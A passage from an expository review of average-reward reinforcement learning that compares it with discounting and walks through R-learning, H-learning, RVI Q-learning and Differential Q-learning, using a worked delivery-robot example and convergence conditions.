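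How convincing this is depends on where γ comes from. If γ is 0.9 because the robot has a 0.1 chance of stopping at each step, turning right is correct. If the designer chose 0.9 only to keep the sum finite, the preference for turning right comes from that choice and not from the task.

The designer could also weight some other set of states. Naik and colleagues accept that this may suit certain applications but note that the agent would need to be told the weights, since it can't observe them as it observes rewards. The agent would also be judged on a process with different starting states from the one it runs in.

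### Discount factors close to 1

Another reply is to raise γ. In the junction example, turning left becomes better at both junctions once γ exceeds 0.95. More generally, if the agent can represent every policy, every finite process has a critical discount factor above which all discounted-optimal policies are Blackwell-optimal and therefore have the best gain. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that this critical value exists and is below 1. At some values of γ, a Blackwell-optimal policy may tie for best with one that is not Blackwell-optimal, so the critical value must be at least as high as any such γ. In the delivery example, the critical value is 0.788, where the two runs tie.

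A finite collection of tasks also has a critical value, which is the largest of the individual tasks' critical values. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this fact for reasoning problems that end after a limited number of steps.

The designer doesn't usually know the critical value, because it depends on how long actions take to affect the reward, which is part of what the agent has to learn. Dewanto and Gallagher estimated it at about 0.83 for a small grid-navigation task. Q-learning found worse policies with lower values and learned more slowly with higher ones. Changing the number of states or a constant in the reward function changed the critical value. Raising γ toward the critical value doesn't always improve the policy, since the same policy can be optimal on two separate ranges of γ with a different one optimal in between.

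A designer could instead calculate a value of γ that is guaranteed to be high enough. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives the best general bounds. For a deterministic process with whole-number rewards, its bound on the γ needed for the best gain depends only on the number of states and the largest reward. The delivery example has six states and a largest reward of 15, so the bound guarantees that any γ above about 0.9995 is enough. This is much stricter than necessary, because at 0.9995 a reward 2,000 steps away keeps more than a third of its weight, while the robot's longest run takes five steps.

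With random transitions, the critical value can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues constructed a family of processes in which the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or try to reach a state that earns 1 per step forever, with a reward of −1 for each attempt. An attempt succeeds only if the agent makes several successful moves in a row, and any failure sends it back to the start. With seven states, the agent needs six successful moves, each with probability 1/10. Trying has a gain of 1 and staying has a gain of 0, yet staying is discounted-optimal unless γ exceeds about 0.999999. Each additional state brings the critical value ten times closer to 1.

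γ need not be nearly as close to 1 if the designer will accept a gain slightly below the best. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) cites a result that, in weakly communicating processes, γ ≥ 1 − ε/H is enough to come within ε of the best gain. H is the process's diameter, the expected number of steps on the quickest route between the two states that are farthest apart.

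The identity V = g/(1 − γ) leads to a similar bound that uses the span of the bias instead of the diameter:

1. A gain-optimal policy has a discounted value of at least g*/(1 − γ) minus the span from every state. A discounted-optimal policy does at least as well.
2. Average the discounted-optimal policy's values over the states it visits. The average is also at least g*/(1 − γ) minus the span.
3. By the identity, this average equals the policy's gain divided by 1 − γ. Multiplying by 1 − γ shows that its gain is at least g* − (1 − γ) × span.

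In the delivery example, the span is 12, so a discounted-optimal policy loses at most 12(1 − γ) per step. The printer run loses 1 per step, so it cannot be discounted-optimal once γ exceeds 11/12, or about 0.917. This bound is much closer than 0.9995 to the true threshold of 0.788. However, the designer still has to estimate the span, and the argument requires a policy that is best from every state, which may not exist under function approximation.

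*Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards* (Kakade, 2001) gives an earlier bound on how far the gain can fall short. The bound depends on how γ compares with the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops affecting where the process is likely to be. This suits processes with plenty of randomness. A robot on a fixed cycle has no finite mixing time, because its position always depends on where it started, but its span is still finite.

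### Do axioms of rational choice require discounting?

In the arguments so far, the gain is the standard for judging discounting. Some researchers have instead asked which objectives a rational agent could have. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, started from seven axioms about preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Four of the axioms are the standard ones behind expected utility. Two others require that actions the agent will never have the chance to take do not matter, and that its preferences between plans are the same before and after it takes the next action.

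The gain violates the seventh axiom, horizon continuity. Suppose the agent follows one policy for n steps and another policy forever after. Under this axiom, the utility of the plan must approach the utility of following the first policy forever as n grows. But a robot that takes printer runs and then switches permanently to mailroom runs has a gain of 3, whether it switches after a million steps or a billion, while a robot that never switches has a gain of 2.

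Pitis describes the axiom as a mild form of impatience. It requires the distant future to matter less and less. Supporters of average reward reject this requirement for tasks that never end, so the axiom can't settle the dispute, although it shows what the two sides disagree about.

The axioms don't lead to a fixed discount factor either. They imply that utility has the form

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′)]

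where the discount Γ can vary with the state and action. It can even exceed 1 in places, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. A fixed γ satisfies all seven axioms, but so do preferences that no fixed γ can represent. Pitis gives the example of a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths, who can jump down to a lower path but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. With suitable values for plans that include jumps, a three-state model with γ = 0.9 gives −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high one, which reverses their order. Every other fixed γ below 1 fails as well.

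One can always choose rewards so that a model with a fixed γ gives the correct utility for the best policy, but the model may still rank worse policies in the wrong order. As in the argument about function approximation, the fixed discount factor is a problem only for an agent that cannot find the best policy and has to choose among the others.

Later axioms also allow for no discounting. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) generalises two of the axioms in earlier work and shows that a discount factor of 1 corresponds to adding a condition called additivity. These rationality axioms therefore do not determine whether to use the discounted or the average-reward criterion.

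### What averaging costs

Replacing discounted value with gain also has drawbacks. Rewards over any finite period don't affect the gain. This is a particular problem in tasks that end, where every policy has a gain of 0 and the criterion can't rank them. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a discount factor above the critical value separates such policies without further criteria. Bias can also separate them in many cases, but not all. They describe a process in which two policies have the same gain, bias and total reward and differ only in how soon the reward arrives.

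Discounting also makes the mathematics easier. The discounted update replaces every value estimate with the reward plus γ times the next state's estimate. This update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of estimates closer together. If two sets differ by at most 10 in any state and γ = 0.9, they differ by at most 9 after one update and by less than 0.1 after 44. Repeated updates therefore lead to the same answer from any starting point.

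Without discounting, this guarantee no longer holds. Two sets of estimates that differ by 10 in every state still differ by 10 after any number of updates. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the average-reward update for a fixed policy is not a contraction under any measure of distance.

The estimates may not even settle. Suppose a robot always makes printer runs and updates its bias estimates for Home and the printer by subtracting the gain of 2 from each reward. If both estimates start at 0, they become −2 and 2 after one update, return to 0 after the next, and alternate forever. In this case, moving each estimate only halfway to its new value fixes the problem. The estimates become −1 and 1, the correct centred values, and stay there.

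Average-reward methods usually need some assumption about the process, because a policy's long-run average reward may otherwise depend on the starting state. The theory of discounted values applies to every finite process, so the designer doesn't have to check whether such an assumption holds.

### How much data the two criteria need

For many years the theory of learning from samples was less complete for average reward than for discounting, but the two are now much closer. Besides their result on the span, Zurek and Chen established, up to constant factors, how many samples are needed for discounted value and for processes with a limited diameter, when the learner fixes the number in advance. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the total number of samples needed in the worst case is proportional to the expression in each row below, times a logarithmic factor that is the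 same in every row.

| Goal | Samples |
|---|---|
| Discounted value within ε of the best | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Gain within ε of the best, when the span plus 1 is at most H | SAH / ε² |
| Gain within ε of the best, when the diameter is at most D | SAD / ε² |

The first row looks much worse because ε means something different there. Discounted values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so an error of ε per step corresponds to an error of ε/(1 − γ) in the discounted value. Substituting this gives SA/((1 − γ)ε²). The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead a discounted agent looks, plays the same role as the span or the diameter. With γ = 0.99 it is 100. The delivery example has a diameter of 5 and, after dividing its rewards by 15 to bring them into range, an H of 1.8. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't predict how many samples a particular robot will need, but they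 show that learning without discounting need not require more samples.

A discounted method can also reach the best possible rate for average reward. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from its samples and solves the estimated model with a suitable γ. With 1 − γ set to about ε/H, a simple analysis gives a sample requirement proportional to H/ε³, so halving the permitted error ε would take eight times as much data. This was the best known result for the approach in 2022. Zurek and Chen show that H/ε² is enough, so halving the error takes only four times as much data.

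Solving the estimated model without discounting achieves the rate in the third row and doesn't require knowing the diameter. The span is never larger than the diameter, so the discounted method has the stronger guarantee, but its γ has to be tuned to the span.

The gap has also narrowed for temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts each state's value estimate towards the latest reward plus the estimate for the next state. Tian and colleagues studied TD learning for a fixed policy whose states don't recur on a fixed cycle. They made the solution unique by requiring the bias estimates to be centred. Estimating the correction without systematic error takes two independent samples, so their main algorithm follows two separate runs of the process.

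The amount of data their algorithm needs grows with the square of a condition number, which measures how hard it is to determine the parameters from the data. Discounted TD learning scales the same way, while most earlier average-reward results scaled with the fourth power. The condition numbers in the two settings are different quantities, so equal scaling doesn't mean both need the same amount of data. The discounted condition number contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ) and grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

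### The discount factor as an algorithm setting

Zurek and Chen's method discounts in order to maximise the gain. It uses γ as a setting of the algorithm, like the step size, and most of the objections above do not apply to this use. Naik and colleagues allow for it, suggesting, for example, that an algorithm could estimate discounted values and maximise their average under the stationary distribution. By the identity, γ would then affect how well the algorithm learns but not its goal.

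A discount can help even an agent whose goal doesn't include one, mainly by reducing noise. Rewards far in the future depend on many random events, so an estimate that gives them full weight varies a lot from one sample to the next. Lowering γ reduces this variation but introduces a systematic error. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a theoretical result that this tradeoff is often worthwhile when rewards are rare, even with γ below the critical value.

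The same trade-off appears in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that seems to raise its reward. Baxter and Bartlett used a discount to reduce the noise in estimates of the gain's gradient, but this made the estimates biased. Kakade later showed that the biased gradient is the exact gradient of a related discounted problem, and gave a bound on the policies that result from following it.

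Noise may not be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues studied actor-critic algorithms, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates values that guide the actor's learning. They aimed to maximize undiscounted total reward, and varied the critic's discount factor from 0.95 to 1 in six simulated robot tasks. The best setting was always below 1.

They then used extra sampled transitions to reduce the noise in the critic's targets. With a discount factor of 0.99, this did little harm. With a factor of 1, performance dropped significantly in four of the six tasks, although less noise should have helped. The researchers concluded that a longer horizon also makes it harder for the neural network to learn useful features of the states. These tasks ended after at most 1,000 steps, so the result may not carry over fully to continuing ones.

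If γ is only a setting, the designer should choose it by the gain of the policy it produces. A designer could train the delivery robot with γ at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and measure the reward per step of each resulting policy. With accurate value estimates, these rewards would be 2, 3 and 3, and the designer could pick whichever of the last two settings learned faster. Comparing discounted values at Home across settings would be misleading, because the printer run has a value of 18.95 at γ = 0.9 and the mailroom run has a value of 9.14 at γ = 0.8, even though the mailroom run earns more per step.

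## How did R-learning learn an average without a model?

Policy iteration and value iteration need a model of the environment, meaning the probability of every transition and the expected reward for every action. A robot starting work in an unfamiliar building has no model. It observes only its state, its action, the reward and the next state. Q-learning can learn from these observations alone, but it discounts future rewards. In 1993 Anton Schwartz of Stanford University introduced R-learning in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*. He modelled it on Q-learning, and it learns from the same observations without discounting, which he argued was neither desirable nor necessary.

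### The two updates

Schwartz's companion paper, *Thinking Locally to Act Globally* (1993), sets out the algorithm in full. The agent keeps a table with a value R(s, a) for each action in each state, and a single number ĝ, which is its estimate of the gain. All of them start at zero. Let U(s) be the highest value in state s. After each step, the agent updates the value of the action it took:

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + β [r − ĝ + U(s′) − R(s, a)]

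If that action has the highest value in its state, the agent also updates the gain estimate:

ĝ ← ĝ + α [r + U(s′) − U(s) − ĝ]

The step sizes β and α, both between 0 and 1, set how far each estimate moves. The first update is Q-learning's, except that it subtracts ĝ from the reward and has no γ. The second comes from rearranging the Bellman equation. For the best action, the reward plus the change in bias equals, on average, the gain, and U estimates the bias.

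Suppose the delivery robot uses β = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and starts by choosing the printer run twice.

| Step | Reward | Value update | Gain estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to printer | 0 | Home, printer run: stays at 0 | 0 |
| Printer to Home | 4 | Printer: 0 to 2 | 0.2 |
| Home to printer | 0 | Home, printer run: 0 to 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Printer to Home | 4 | Printer: 2 to 3.31 | 0.42 |

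In the second row, the bracket in the value update is 4 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 4, and half of that is 2. The gain update then uses this new value, giving 4 + 0 − 2 − 0 = 2, and a tenth of that is 0.2. In the third row, the printer's value of 2 raises the value of leaving for the printer, so the reward begins to affect the choice at Home.

If the robot keeps making printer runs, ĝ approaches 2, the correct gain for that policy. The values approach 9 at Home and 11 at the printer. Their difference of 2 is the correct difference in bias. Their sum depends on the step sizes. Here ĝ changes by a tenth as much as the values do, so the two values add up to 20 when ĝ is 2.

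### Why exploratory actions don't change the gain estimate

To find out whether other actions are better, the agent sometimes has to take an action that doesn't have the highest value. These exploratory actions would distort the gain estimate.

Suppose the robot has learned the correct values for the mailroom policy, with Home at 0, the first mailroom stop at 3 and the printer at 1. Leaving for the mailroom gives a sample of 0 + 3 − 0 = 3, which is the correct gain. Leaving for the printer gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, which is too low by 2, the amount of reward that a printer run loses.

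If the robot explores the printer run on one in ten visits to Home and averages the samples from every step, it gets 2.96, which is its actual average reward per step, including exploration. If it leaves out the samples from exploratory steps, it gets 3, the gain of the policy it is trying to learn.

Averaging the plain rewards from the non-exploratory steps would not work either. That average is 3.02, because it includes the reward of 4 for returning from the printer but leaves out the unrewarded step of going there. The term U(s′) − U(s) corrects for this by accounting for where each step starts and ends.

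### Schwartz's case for leaving out the discount factor

Schwartz's first argument was that discounting can favour the wrong behaviour. In one of his examples, an agent on "Earth" can collect 1,000 at once and go to "Hell", or give it up and go to "Heaven". The discounted value favours Hell for every γ below about 0.998. His other arguments concern learning speed and apply even when γ is high enough to favour the right policy.

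Schwartz called one problem with discounting indifference. With γ = 0.99, mailroom runs have a discounted value of 294 at Home. If the robot can also wait at Home for a step, waiting before making the runs is worth 291. This difference of only 1% is easy to miss when the estimates are noisy. Under R-learning the wasted step also lowers the value by 3, but the correct values in the table run only from −3 to 12 if the best action at Home has a value of 0. Subtracting ĝ in effect penalizes the agent for every step. Designers of discounted tasks often add such a penalty by hand, as a negative reward for actions that achieve nothing, but Schwartz pointed out that choosing the right amount requires knowing the best policy in advance.

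The other problem, which Schwartz called ramping, is that Q-learning's values take a long time to climb from zero towards roughly g/(1 − γ). Meanwhile, errors in the estimates can hide the differences between actions. Schwartz tested this on a process with two cycles and one choice between them, much like the delivery example. The shorter cycle gave less reward per step, but its values rose faster, so Q-learning preferred it for a long time. Over 100 runs with γ = 0.99, R-learning learned about seven times as fast as Q-learning. With γ = 0.999, it was more than forty times as fast.

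R-learning has a similar delay. In another experiment, on a 50-state process with distant rewards, Schwartz added 100 to every reward. This raises every policy's gain by 100 without changing their ranking, but R-learning still stalled at first, while ĝ rose from 0 to about 101 with a step size of 0.01. Only ĝ has to rise this far, rather than a whole table of values, but until it does, the values are too high and still rising.

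These processes were small, and Schwartz designed the two-cycle one to bring out ramping, so the speedups are weak evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere. He also counted not having to tune γ as an advantage. But R-learning has a second step size to tune, which Shtossel and colleagues describe as a known weakness.

Schwartz also showed that Q-learning is a special case of R-learning. If the process stops permanently with probability 1 − γ at each step, every policy has a gain of 0, and R-learning's value update matches Q-learning's in the original process.

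### How weak exploration locks in the wrong cycle

Mahadevan's 1996 study tested R-learning more thoroughly, in a grid world with random outcomes and in a simulated robot environment, varying the step sizes and the amount of exploration. R-learning could outperform Q-learning in both, but only after fine-tuning. It was quite sensitive to the method of exploration and sometimes settled into a suboptimal cycle.

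After the two printer runs in the table above, for example, the delivery robot's value for the printer run at Home is 0.9, and its value for the mailroom run is still the initial 0. If the robot always takes the highest-valued action, it will never try the mailroom. Its estimates are correct for the policy it follows, so nothing in its experience indicates a mistake, and it earns 2 per step forever instead of 3.

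Occasional exploration helps, but one mailroom run is not enough. Each update passes information back by only one state, so the reward of 15 raises the value of the last stop on the first run and the stop before it on the second, and it doesn't reach the estimate at Home until the fifth. Until then, each mailroom run lowers the estimate at Home, because the update subtracts ĝ and the value of the next stop doesn't yet include the reward. In the next table, the robot has settled on printer runs, and after each exploratory mailroom run it makes enough of them for ĝ to return to 2.

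| Exploratory mailroom runs so far | Value of mailroom run at Home | Value of printer run at Home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| 4 | −4.0 | −2.9 |
| 5 | −4.2 | −4.3 |

After the fifth run, the mailroom has the higher value and the robot switches to it. The mailroom stops have only one action each, so steps from them count as non-exploratory and the reward of 15 raises ĝ. A higher ĝ lowers the values along the printer run. Schwartz had described this effect as an advantage, since it helps the agent abandon an old policy when a better one becomes available.

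In his experiments the agent took a random action 5% of the time. At that rate the delivery robot would choose the mailroom on one in forty visits to Home, so five mailroom runs would take about 200 visits. If its designer reduced exploration to zero before then, as is common once performance levels off, the robot would keep choosing the printer.

Longer cycles can be much harder to discover. Suppose the robot could also turn back at each of the four mailroom stops, and turning back had the higher value at all of them. It would then have to pick the right action at random five times in a row. With a 1 in 40 chance each time, it would complete about one attempt in 100 million.

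### Updating one state at a time

A learning agent updates only the state it is in, whereas classical methods usually update all states together. This difference matters for relative value iteration, the standard way to keep undiscounted values from growing without limit. Relative value iteration is ordinary value iteration with the current value of a fixed reference state subtracted from every update. That value converges to the gain, so the method needs no separate gain estimate.

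*Learning Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Average Cost* (Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar, 2001) notes that early average-reward learning algorithms did not build on this method, which may fail to converge when states are updated at different times. For example, suppose that at each step a robot is at its dock with probability 0.1 and out on the floor with probability 0.9, wherever it was before. All rewards are 0, so the gain is 0 and both states have the same bias. The dock is the reference state, and the initial estimates are 1 for the dock and 0 for the floor.

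If both states update together, both estimates become −0.9 and then 0, the correct value. If instead the floor updates first in each round and the dock second, each using the latest estimates, the dock's estimate goes from 1 to −1.71, 2.20, −3.16 and 4.34, and exceeds 800 after 20 rounds.

The trouble arises because the dock's estimate is both the value of one state and the amount subtracted from every update. When it is too high, the floor's next estimate comes out too low. The dock's update then combines this low estimate with the same excessive subtraction, so the dock's estimate overshoots and becomes too low.

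With a separate gain estimate held at 0, the same sequence of updates brings the values of both states to about 0.11. Each new value estimate is then an average of old ones plus a fixed amount, so no single update can increase the largest error. R-learning's ĝ isn't fixed, but with a small α it changes slowly compared with the values. If ĝ is wrong, the values drift up or down together until ĝ is corrected.

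Smaller updates are another remedy. In the dock example, the estimates converge if each one moves only halfway to its new value. Abounadi and colleagues proved that a learning algorithm can be based on relative value iteration if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the agent keeps updating every action in every state often enough.

### Singh's variants and H-learning

Singh (1994), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Average-Payoff Markovian Decision Processes*, derived several algorithms from the average-reward equations, some for evaluating a fixed policy and others for finding the best one. According to Abounadi and colleagues, one of the algorithms for finding the best policy slightly modifies R-learning by updating the gain estimate at every step. Another estimates the gain similarly to an earlier method by Jalali and Ferguson, which updates states one at a time using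 a known model.

Prasad Tadepalli and DoKyeong Ok built H-learning on the same earlier method, but had the agent learn the model. The agent estimates transition probabilities and rewards from experience, then uses them in the Bellman equation to update a value h(s) for each state. Like R-learning, it updates the gain estimate only after non-exploratory actions. In *Model-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Tadepalli and Ok found that H-learning converged faster and more robustly than its discounted counterpart.

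*Auto-Exploratory Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Ok and Tadepalli, 1996) describes a version of H-learning that always takes the highest-valued action but still explores unfamiliar states. It did better than ordinary H-learning with random exploration or with exploration based on how recently or how often the agent had tried something. Starting the gain estimate too high can make an agent explore in this way. If the delivery robot started with ĝ = 10, its first printer run would lower that run's value at Home to −5, so it would try the mailroom next.

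Using a model can take a lot of computation, because the agent has to consider every possible next state. Proper and Tadepalli (2006), in *Scaling Model-Based Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Product Delivery*, applied H-learning to four trucks supplying five shops, a problem with about 19.5 billion states. They separated the effects of the trucks' actions from the random effects of customers' purchases, so the agent no longer had to list every combination of purchases. They also replaced the exhaustive search over the trucks' joint actions with one that improved one truck's action at a time. Together, these changes cut the time for a run from 148 seconds to 15. The version that separated these effects also earned a higher average reward than ordinary H-learning and a hand-written scheduling rule.

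### The missing convergence proof and later use

Schwartz acknowledged that he had not proved that R-learning converges. Abounadi and colleagues report that Singh and Mahadevan did not supply a convergence analysis either. Their own paper gave the first full proofs for average-reward versions of Q-learning in 2001, but for two other algorithms. Good results in experiments don't fill this gap, because an agent that has settled into a poor cycle can look just like one that has converged. (Differential Q-learning, which also keeps a separate gain estimate, later came with a proof.)

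*Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020) lists the algorithms of Schwartz and Singh as the earliest of their kind known to its authors. R-learning soon became a standard baseline. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Automatic Guided Vehicle Scheduling* (Ok, 1994) compared it with Q-learning, H-learning and a discounted model-based method on scheduling driverless vehicles in factories.

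The SMART algorithm extends R-learning to actions of varying length. It subtracts ĝ times the action's duration from the reward, and estimates the gain as total reward divided by total time. If the delivery robot treats a whole run as one action and ĝ is 3, the printer run scores 4 − 2·3 = −2 and the mailroom run scores 15 − 5·3 = 0, the same as in the step-by-step version.

Shtossel and colleagues point out that SMART's long-run average responds slowly when rewards or durations change over time. Their 2026 variant of R-learning instead averages the reward rates of individual actions using a modified harmonic mean. The two averages can differ even when nothing changes over time. If a robot tosses a coin to choose between runs with rates of 2 and 3, the harmonic mean is 2.4, but the robot earns 19/7, or about 2.71, per step. The harmonic mean would be correct if both runs gave the same reward.

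## What does Differential Q-learning change, and when does it converge?

R-learning keeps a separate estimate of the gain but was introduced without a convergence proof. Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar proved in 2001 that their algorithm, RVI Q-learning, converges. It builds on the classical method of relative value iteration (RVI) and takes its gain estimate from the table of values. Differential Q-learning, published two decades later, keeps a separate gain estimate and has a convergence proof.

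### A gain estimate taken from the table

Both newer algorithms keep a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After each step, RVI Q-learning makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − f(Q) + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the step size and f is the reference function, which calculates a single number from the table. The simplest reference function is the value of one state-action pair, chosen in advance. The mean and the maximum of all the values are other options.

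A number from the table can serve as the gain estimate because the Bellman equation doesn't fix the overall level of the values. If every value is too high by 1, f(Q) is also too high by 1, so the next updates subtract too much and the values come down. They settle at the level where f(Q) equals g*. In the delivery example, if the reference pair is leaving Home for the mailroom, its value settles at 3. The value of leaving for the printer settles at 1, because a printer run loses 2 units of reward.

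The weakness of a single reference pair is that its value changes only when the agent visits it. Suppose the reference pair is the return from the printer, with a value of 0, and the robot has settled on mailroom runs. Until it next explores the printer, it subtracts 0 instead of 3 on every step, and the mailroom values keep climbing. When it does visit the pair, the subtracted amount changes and all the other values have to adjust.

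If the agent can never revisit the reference pair, the values may not converge. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* shows this with a process that leaves its starting state for good and then earns 2 per step. With the starting state as the reference, the subtracted amount never reached 2, so the other state's value grew without limit. The convergence proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent keeps updating every pair.

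### The two updates of Differential Q-learning

In the same paper, Yi Wan, Abhishek Naik and Richard Sutton introduced Differential Q-learning, which has no reference function. It keeps a gain estimate ĝ and calculates one temporal-difference (TD) error per step:

δ = r − ĝ + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

It then uses this error for both updates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

ĝ ← ĝ + ηαδ

The positive constant η sets how fast the gain estimate moves relative to the values. A positive error means the step turned out better than the estimates implied. The action's value or the gain estimate may have been too low, or the next state's value too high, and one error isn't enough to determine which. The errors over a whole cycle give clearer evidence about the gain. If the robot takes its highest-valued action on every step and the values hardly change during the run, the value terms cancel, and the five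 errors of a mailroom run add up to 15 − 5ĝ. This sum is 5 when ĝ = 2, so the run raises ĝ, and −5 when ĝ = 4, so the run lowers it.

The table below shows the delivery robot's first two printer runs, with every estimate starting at 0, α = 0.5 and η = 0.2.

| Step | Reward | TD error | Value update | Gain estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to printer | 0 | 0 | Home, printer run: stays at 0 | 0 |
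| Printer to Home | 4 | 4 | Printer: 0 to 2 | 0.4 |
| Home to printer | 0 | 1.6 | Home, printer run: 0 to 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Printer to Home | 4 | 2.24 | Printer: 2 to 3.12 | 0.784 |

The same updates work on simulated experience. If the robot has a model of the building, it can pick a state and an action, generate the outcome from the model and update as if it had made the move. The researchers call this version Differential Q-planning.

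### Why it can learn from exploratory actions

An agent learns off-policy when it follows one policy, the behaviour policy, while learning about another, the target policy. Q-learning algorithms normally do this, because they learn about the best policy while taking some exploratory actions.

In off-policy learning, averaging the observed rewards estimates the gain of the policy the agent follows, not the one it is learning. For example, a delivery robot that tosses a coin at Home earns 19/7, or about 2.71, per step, while the policy it should learn earns 3. If the robot subtracted 2.71 in its value updates, the errors from each mailroom run would still add up to about 1.4, and the values would rise forever.

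The TD error avoids this problem because, once the estimates are correct, its expected value is zero for every action, including inferior ones. For example, one correct set of values is −2 for going from Home to the mailroom, −4 for going from Home to the printer, and −1 for returning from the printer. Going to the printer then gives an error of 0 − 3 + (−1) − (−4) = 0, so the robot can make this inferior choice any number of times without moving ĝ away from 3.

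Differential Q-learning can use every step to update its gain estimate, including exploratory ones, because it compares the outcome with the value of the action taken. R-learning has to leave exploratory steps out of its estimate because it compares the outcome with the highest action value in the current state.

The same idea works for prediction, where the agent evaluates a fixed target policy. Differential TD-learning keeps one value per state and multiplies both updates by the importance-sampling ratio, which is the target policy's probability of the chosen action divided by the behaviour policy's. The paper tests it on a process with two five-step loops. Going left earns 1 immediately, and going right earns 2 at the end of the loop. The target policy picks each direction half the time and has a gain of 0.3 per step. The behaviour policy goes left 90% of the time and has a gain of 0.22.

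Multiplying the observed rewards by the ratio would not correct their average. The ratio for going left is 0.5/0.9, which correctly brings that loop's contribution to 0.5 per trip. But the reward for going right arrives four steps after the choice, when only one action is possible and the ratio is 1, so its contribution stays at 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The weighted average is 0.7/5 = 0.14, even further from 0.3. In the experiment, the errors in Differential TD-learning's values and gain estimate both went to zero. In a separate test where the agent followed the target policy itself, the algorithm was also less sensitive to its step sizes than an older method that averages rewards.

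### How the proof works

The convergence proof starts from a simple relationship between the two updates. Every change to ĝ is η times the change to some entry of the table, so

ĝ = η × (sum of all action values) + constant

The constant depends only on the initial estimates and is 0 if they all start at 0. After the four steps in the table above, the values add up to 0.8 + 3.12 = 3.92, and ĝ is a fifth of that, 0.784.

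Substituting this expression for ĝ in the value update gives a single update of the same form as RVI Q-learning's, where ĝ is a reference function f(Q) that sums the whole table. The 2001 theory did not cover this function because it required f(Q) to rise by exactly 1 when every value rises by 1. In the delivery example, which has seven state-action pairs, raising every value by 1 with η = 0.2 raises f(Q) by 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. Wan, Naik and Sutton extended the theory to allow a rise of any positive amount u.

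Their argument then compares two versions of the algorithm. As the step sizes shrink, the random errors average out and the estimates follow a smooth path given by a differential equation. If the algorithm subtracted the true g*, the path y would never move away from any solution of the Bellman equation, and it would eventually settle at one. The path of the actual algorithm differs from y by the same amount z in every entry of the table, and z changes at the rate

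dz/dt = −uz + g* − f(y)

The term −uz pulls z towards a fixed level, so both paths converge. The actual path converges to the solution where the gain estimate equals g*.

In the delivery example with η = 0.2 and all estimates starting at 0, the seven values must add up to 3/0.2 = 15. If the best action at Home had a value of 0, they would add up to 29, so each must be 2 lower. This gives the values of −2, −4 and −1 used above, and 1, 4, 7 and 10 for the four mailroom stops. A different η or different initial estimates would shift all seven values by the same amount without changing the robot's choice.

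### Five conditions for convergence

The theorem for Differential Q-learning has five conditions:

1. The process is communicating.
2. The action values that solve the Bellman equation are unique up to an added constant.
3. Each state-action pair has its own step size, which shrinks at a suitable rate as the agent updates that pair.
4. The agent updates every pair infinitely often.
5. The ratio between the update frequencies of the most-updated and least-updated pairs is finite.

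Under these conditions, with probability 1, ĝ converges to g*, the table converges to a solution of the Bellman equation, and the gain of the policy that picks the highest-valued actions converges to g*.

A step size of 1/n for the nth update of a state-action pair satisfies the third condition. These step sizes add up to infinity, so the agent can correct any initial error, but their squares have a finite sum, so the effect of noise fades to zero. A constant step size, which is common in practice, doesn't satisfy the condition.

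The fifth condition rules out some ways of reducing exploration. Suppose the delivery robot tries the printer run with probability 1/k on its kth visit to Home. It will make infinitely many printer runs, which satisfies the fourth condition, but only about 14 in the first million visits. The ratio between the two actions' update counts grows without limit, which violates the fifth condition. A fixed probability of 1/10 satisfies both conditions.

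Discounted Q-learning doesn't need this balance or a coordinated schedule of step sizes. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* explains that the difference arises because the average-reward version lacks a contraction. Without discounting, updating some entries much more often than others can make the estimates diverge, as with the robot at its dock. Balanced updates make the algorithm behave, on average, as if it updated the whole table together.

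A convergence proof must first show that the estimates stay bounded. The 2001 analysis of RVI Q-learning relied on an unproven assertion for this step, and the 2021 analysis of Differential Q-learning used an incorrect argument. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) supplied the missing proof, so the convergence results hold.

### When separate cycles tie for best

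The second condition can fail in ordinary tasks. Suppose the delivery robot has a second depot, the Annex, with its own mailroom run and the same rewards. The robot can drive between Home and the Annex in one step, for a reward of 0. Repeating the run from either depot earns 3 per step, so both cycles are optimal. Each drive between depots earns 3 less than the gain, so a robot that kept switching would have a lower average reward.

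As in the earlier two-state example where the agent could stay in either state, the Bellman equation limits the difference between the values of Home and the Annex, here to 3, but doesn't determine it. The solutions have two degrees of freedom, which are the overall level of the values and the difference between the two depots' values.

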